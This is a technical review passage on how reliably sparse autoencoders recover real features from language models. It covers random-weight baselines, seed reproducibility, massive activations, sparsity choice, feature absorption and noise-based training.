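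A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it shouldn't find learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this as a test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In another comparison, they kept the trained weights but replaced each input token's vector with fresh Gaussian noise.

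A language model was used to score 100 units from each SAE. It read examples of text that activated a unit and described what they had in common. It then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens really activated the unit.

The scores for trained and random transformers overlapped in the largest models, but random transformers scored lower in the smallest. Scores were close to chance at every size when the input was Gaussian noise.

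Every SAE in the main experiments had exactly 32 active units per token, including those trained on Gaussian inputs, so imposing sparsity was not enough to make units interpretable. The text also had to supply some structure, and a random network evidently preserves much of it.

A single layer of random weights preserves sparse structure in its input. If x is a sparse sum of atoms, x = Ds, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)s, a sparse sum of different atoms with the same activations. An SAE could then find a unit for the word "serendipitous" in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network with ReLU units can make its inputs look sparser. They leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing sparsity matters more.

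The scores didn't capture one difference between the units. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as would be expected if they represented more abstract things. In random models, units in later layers still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They leave open whether SAEs do find such things in trained models.

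Trained and random networks differ more clearly in some other comparisons. Anthropic's 2023 study found that automatic scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is an unusually easy case for a random network, because rare words already correspond to meaningful concepts. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

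*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the dictionaries themselves, using two SAEs that the research group EleutherAI trained in the same way, one on a small language model and the other on a random copy of it. It measures each atom's leverage, which is high if the other atoms barely cover its direction. Leverage was almost uniform for the random model but uneven for the trained one, in all ten layers tested. SAE training alone doesn't create this unevenness, so the unevenness must reflect something in the trained model. The comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and doesn't identify which atoms are real features.

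### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version, they fixed the atoms at random directions and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each atom move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at least 0.8.

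The table gives the share of variance explained by JumpReLU SAEs with 160 active units, and the scores of BatchTopK SAEs on a test of causal editing. In that test, researchers change a model's activations so that the model will, for example, place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The editing scores cover SAEs with 160 or more active units, except the frozen encoder's score, which covers only 160.

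| SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen atoms | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen atoms | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But the close matches in the table all come from the soft-frozen version, whose cosine limit of 0.8 lets each atom turn by up to 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature has a cosine of about 0.1 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.68, so soft-frozen atoms can learn a lot. The strictly frozen versions are better controls, and they did clearly worse on both measures.

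The criticism is more convincing for tests that depend only on when a unit is active. With 225 active units, the best single unit identified concepts such as a text's sentiment with an accuracy of 0.70, whether the atoms were trained or frozen. This is expected because the encoder could still learn useful activation patterns when the atoms were random. But even a frozen encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, one is likely to match a concept fairly well by chance.

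Random units do poorly on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports retrieval tests on formal mathematics, knowledge graphs and terms in different languages. The method uses an SAE's units as an index and gives more weight to rare ones. With a random encoder of the same width and about the same average sparsity, it did worse on every task than the model's ordinary activations, so its success depended on what the SAE had learned. That success still doesn't show that each unit represents a separate feature of the model.

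### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE finds features that belong to the model, retraining it from different random weights should find them again, but often it doesn't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Paulo and Belrose on Llama-3-8B, in which two runs shared only about 30% of their features.

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, to see which features reappeared. They counted two features as the same if their atoms had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

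The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Their automatically generated descriptions referred more often to the surface form of the text, and "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable features. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

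Although the unstable atoms differed between runs, they occupied much the same subspace, so they weren't simply random. If the activations fill a plane evenly, for example, any two perpendicular atoms describe them equally well, so each run can settle on a different pair. The plane is then a property of the model, but the choice of atoms comes from the SAE. Sparse coding has the same problem with Gaussian data.

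Delisle and Tan found the opposite pattern among the most important features. They ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In the five worst-affected models, which included GPT-2, on average 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions. In the middle layers they studied, these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Let v be this direction and u a direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. An SAE can represent a value s along v in more than one way:

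$$s\,v \;=\; \frac{s}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2}\;+\;\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}$$

The left side uses one atom, and the right side uses two whose u parts cancel. Nothing favors either form in a TopK SAE with activations to spare, and u differs between runs. Removing one of the two atoms leaves an uncancelled error of length s/2 along u. This makes the atom look very important, although the model may not use u. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that was perpendicular to v caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

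The two studies are compatible because these misleading atoms make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features at random, so their results mostly reflect the other 99%. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across whole dictionaries.

An L1 penalty largely solves the problem. In the equation above, the single atom's total activation is s and the pair's is 1.41s, so the penalty is smaller for the single atom. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 term to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Input noise might have a similar effect, since two perpendicular active units let through twice as much noise as one, but no one seems to have tried it.

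Another solution is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that reappeared to 73–99.5%. The share across whole dictionaries was still only 44–68%, so massive activations explain the worst disagreements but not most of them.

The dominant direction also distorts the usual measure of accuracy. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along one direction. The SAEs failed to explain 33% of the variance in other directions.

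Agreement between runs is also limited evidence that SAEs have found the true features. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with 100 known atoms in 80 dimensions. Matched atoms from two runs of a standard TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true atoms, perhaps because the runs made some of the same mistakes.

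Wang and colleagues then trained every initial segment of the dictionary to reconstruct the data as well as possible, which puts the most common atoms first. This raised the average cosine similarity with the true dictionary to 0.81. On Gemma-2-2B, where the true dictionary is unknown, it made the earliest features more consistent between runs but lowered average consistency across the whole dictionary.

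### The wrong number of active units

Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a language model, but training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing k or the weight of the sparsity penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report that a poor choice causes the autoencoder to learn incorrect features.

A small example shows how this happens. Features 1 and 2 are perpendicular and have a value of 1 when present. Each input contains feature 1, feature 2 or both, with equal probability. An SAE has two atoms but can use only one per input. If the atoms match the features, the squared error is 1 on inputs that contain both features and 0 on the others. If atom 2 tilts 32 degrees towards feature 1, the total error over the three kinds of input falls from 1 to 0.38. The dictionary with the lowest loss therefore contains an atom that mixes the two features.

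Allowing two active units doesn't fully solve the problem. The true atoms then reconstruct every input perfectly, but so does any pair of atoms spread further apart, so the reconstruction error is zero either way. This ambiguity is less harmful in high dimensions, where sparse sums leave most of the space empty.

In this example, the features aren't even positively correlated. Each is present in two-thirds of inputs, so if they were independent they would occur together in 44% of inputs, but they do so in only 33%. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that, in general, SAEs mix features because the features often occur together, whether or not they are correlated.

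Setting the right sparsity isn't enough to recover the true features either. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with the correct number of atoms and active units. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance.

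BatchTopK recovered 85% of the features in Tang and colleagues' much less crowded benchmark. If we estimate interference as before, its standard deviation is about 0.11 in that benchmark and 0.45 here. This may explain part of the difference, but not why TopK performed so well.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were common. All four types explained 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not show that TopK had recovered several times as many features as the others.

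### Absorption and larger dictionaries

Feature absorption is harder to notice than a bad reconstruction. When a Labrador unit has absorbed part of the dog feature, all the examples that activate the dog unit still contain dogs, so someone who reads them will think the unit represents dogs correctly. The fault shows up only in text that mentions dogs without activating the dog unit.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue against the worry that larger dictionaries will only make this worse by splitting general features into ever more specific ones. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed atoms, and prove that, with suitable sparsity and data, SAEs of increasing size then recover more and more of these atoms, starting with the most common. A large enough dictionary should therefore contain both the general feature and the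 specific ones.

They tested these predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 units had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

At every level of the hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery was best in one of the two largest SAEs. In some cases, a general feature faded at intermediate SAE sizes and returned at larger ones.

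This seems to conflict with Dorrell's analysis, in which extra atoms eventually replace general features with combinations. The two analyses use different losses. Dorrell's has an L1 penalty, which is smaller when one atom describes a labrador than when two do. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg limit only the number of active units, so a dictionary can use both atoms within that limit. The L1 penalty that makes important features reproducible may therefore also encourage absorption.

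These results are the best evidence so far that many SAE features reflect the model and its data rather than one SAE training run. They don't prove that the features are the true ones, since different SAEs can make the same mistakes. Embedding models may also be easier to decompose than the middle layers of a language model.

### Training the model on noise instead

It would be simpler if a model's own units were interpretable. Bricken and colleagues suggested that noisy training might help by reducing polysemanticity, the tendency of one unit to respond to several unrelated things. Their main reason was that noise leads to different receptive fields from sparse coding, but this is weak evidence about the units of a language model.

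Negative biases provide a better reason, because noisy training produces them and they can filter out interference. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting a small network with negative biases led more of its units to respond to only one feature. The benefit was limited because units became more polysemantic as the features became more frequent.

Noise is unlikely to help everywhere in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that individual dimensions of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole stream and the weights that read it to match would leave the outputs unchanged. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so it doesn't favor any of these dimensions. At best it could affect units that have an activation function, such as those in the feedforward layers. Even there, if a layer has more features than units,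 some units must still represent more than one feature.

The sparser GPT-2 models don't resolve the question, because a unit that is active less often can still respond to several unrelated features. For example, a unit that responds to three unrelated features, each present in 0.1% of tokens, is active on at most 0.3% of tokens. It would count as extremely sparse, yet it is as polysemantic as a unit that responds to three common features.

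Noise can produce polysemantic units, although another paper proposed it as a remedy for them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) showed that units can become polysemantic even when there are more than enough of them to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity, and found that both regularization and noise in the units can cause it.

The forum post *Incidental polysemanticity* explains the mechanism for an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the hidden units. The penalty tends to concentrate each feature on the unit where its initial weight is largest, and this is sometimes the same unit for two features. With 256 features and 4,096 units, there are 32,640 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 4,096 chance of sharing that unit, so about eight pairs will start out on the same unit. Training can then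 strengthen the overlap instead of separating the features.

A polysemantic unit thus doesn't prove that a network has run out of capacity, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The results also imply that making a layer wider or its activity sparser won't necessarily give each unit one meaning. They come mostly from small artificial networks, and noise on the inputs may behave differently from noise in the units.

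Diffusion models are the largest networks trained to remove noise, and researchers still use SAEs to interpret them. *SharedSAE* describes a dictionary of 10,240 features for SDXL 1.0, a widely used image generator. The dictionary covers four parts of the network and all 50 image-generation steps. With 20 features active at a time, it explains about 60% of the variance. Suppressing ten features in each part reduced the number of images flagged by a nudity detector from 139 to 1.

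Some channels of a denoiser respond to recognisable things, but the need for SAEs here suggests that training on noise doesn't make every part of a network readable. However, this is a weak test of Bricken and colleagues' proposal. The SAE reconstructs what each attention block adds to the network's running activations, and no activation function gives the individual dimensions of that sum a special status. The noise also enters only at the network's input, so earlier layers may have removed much of it before it reaches these blocks.
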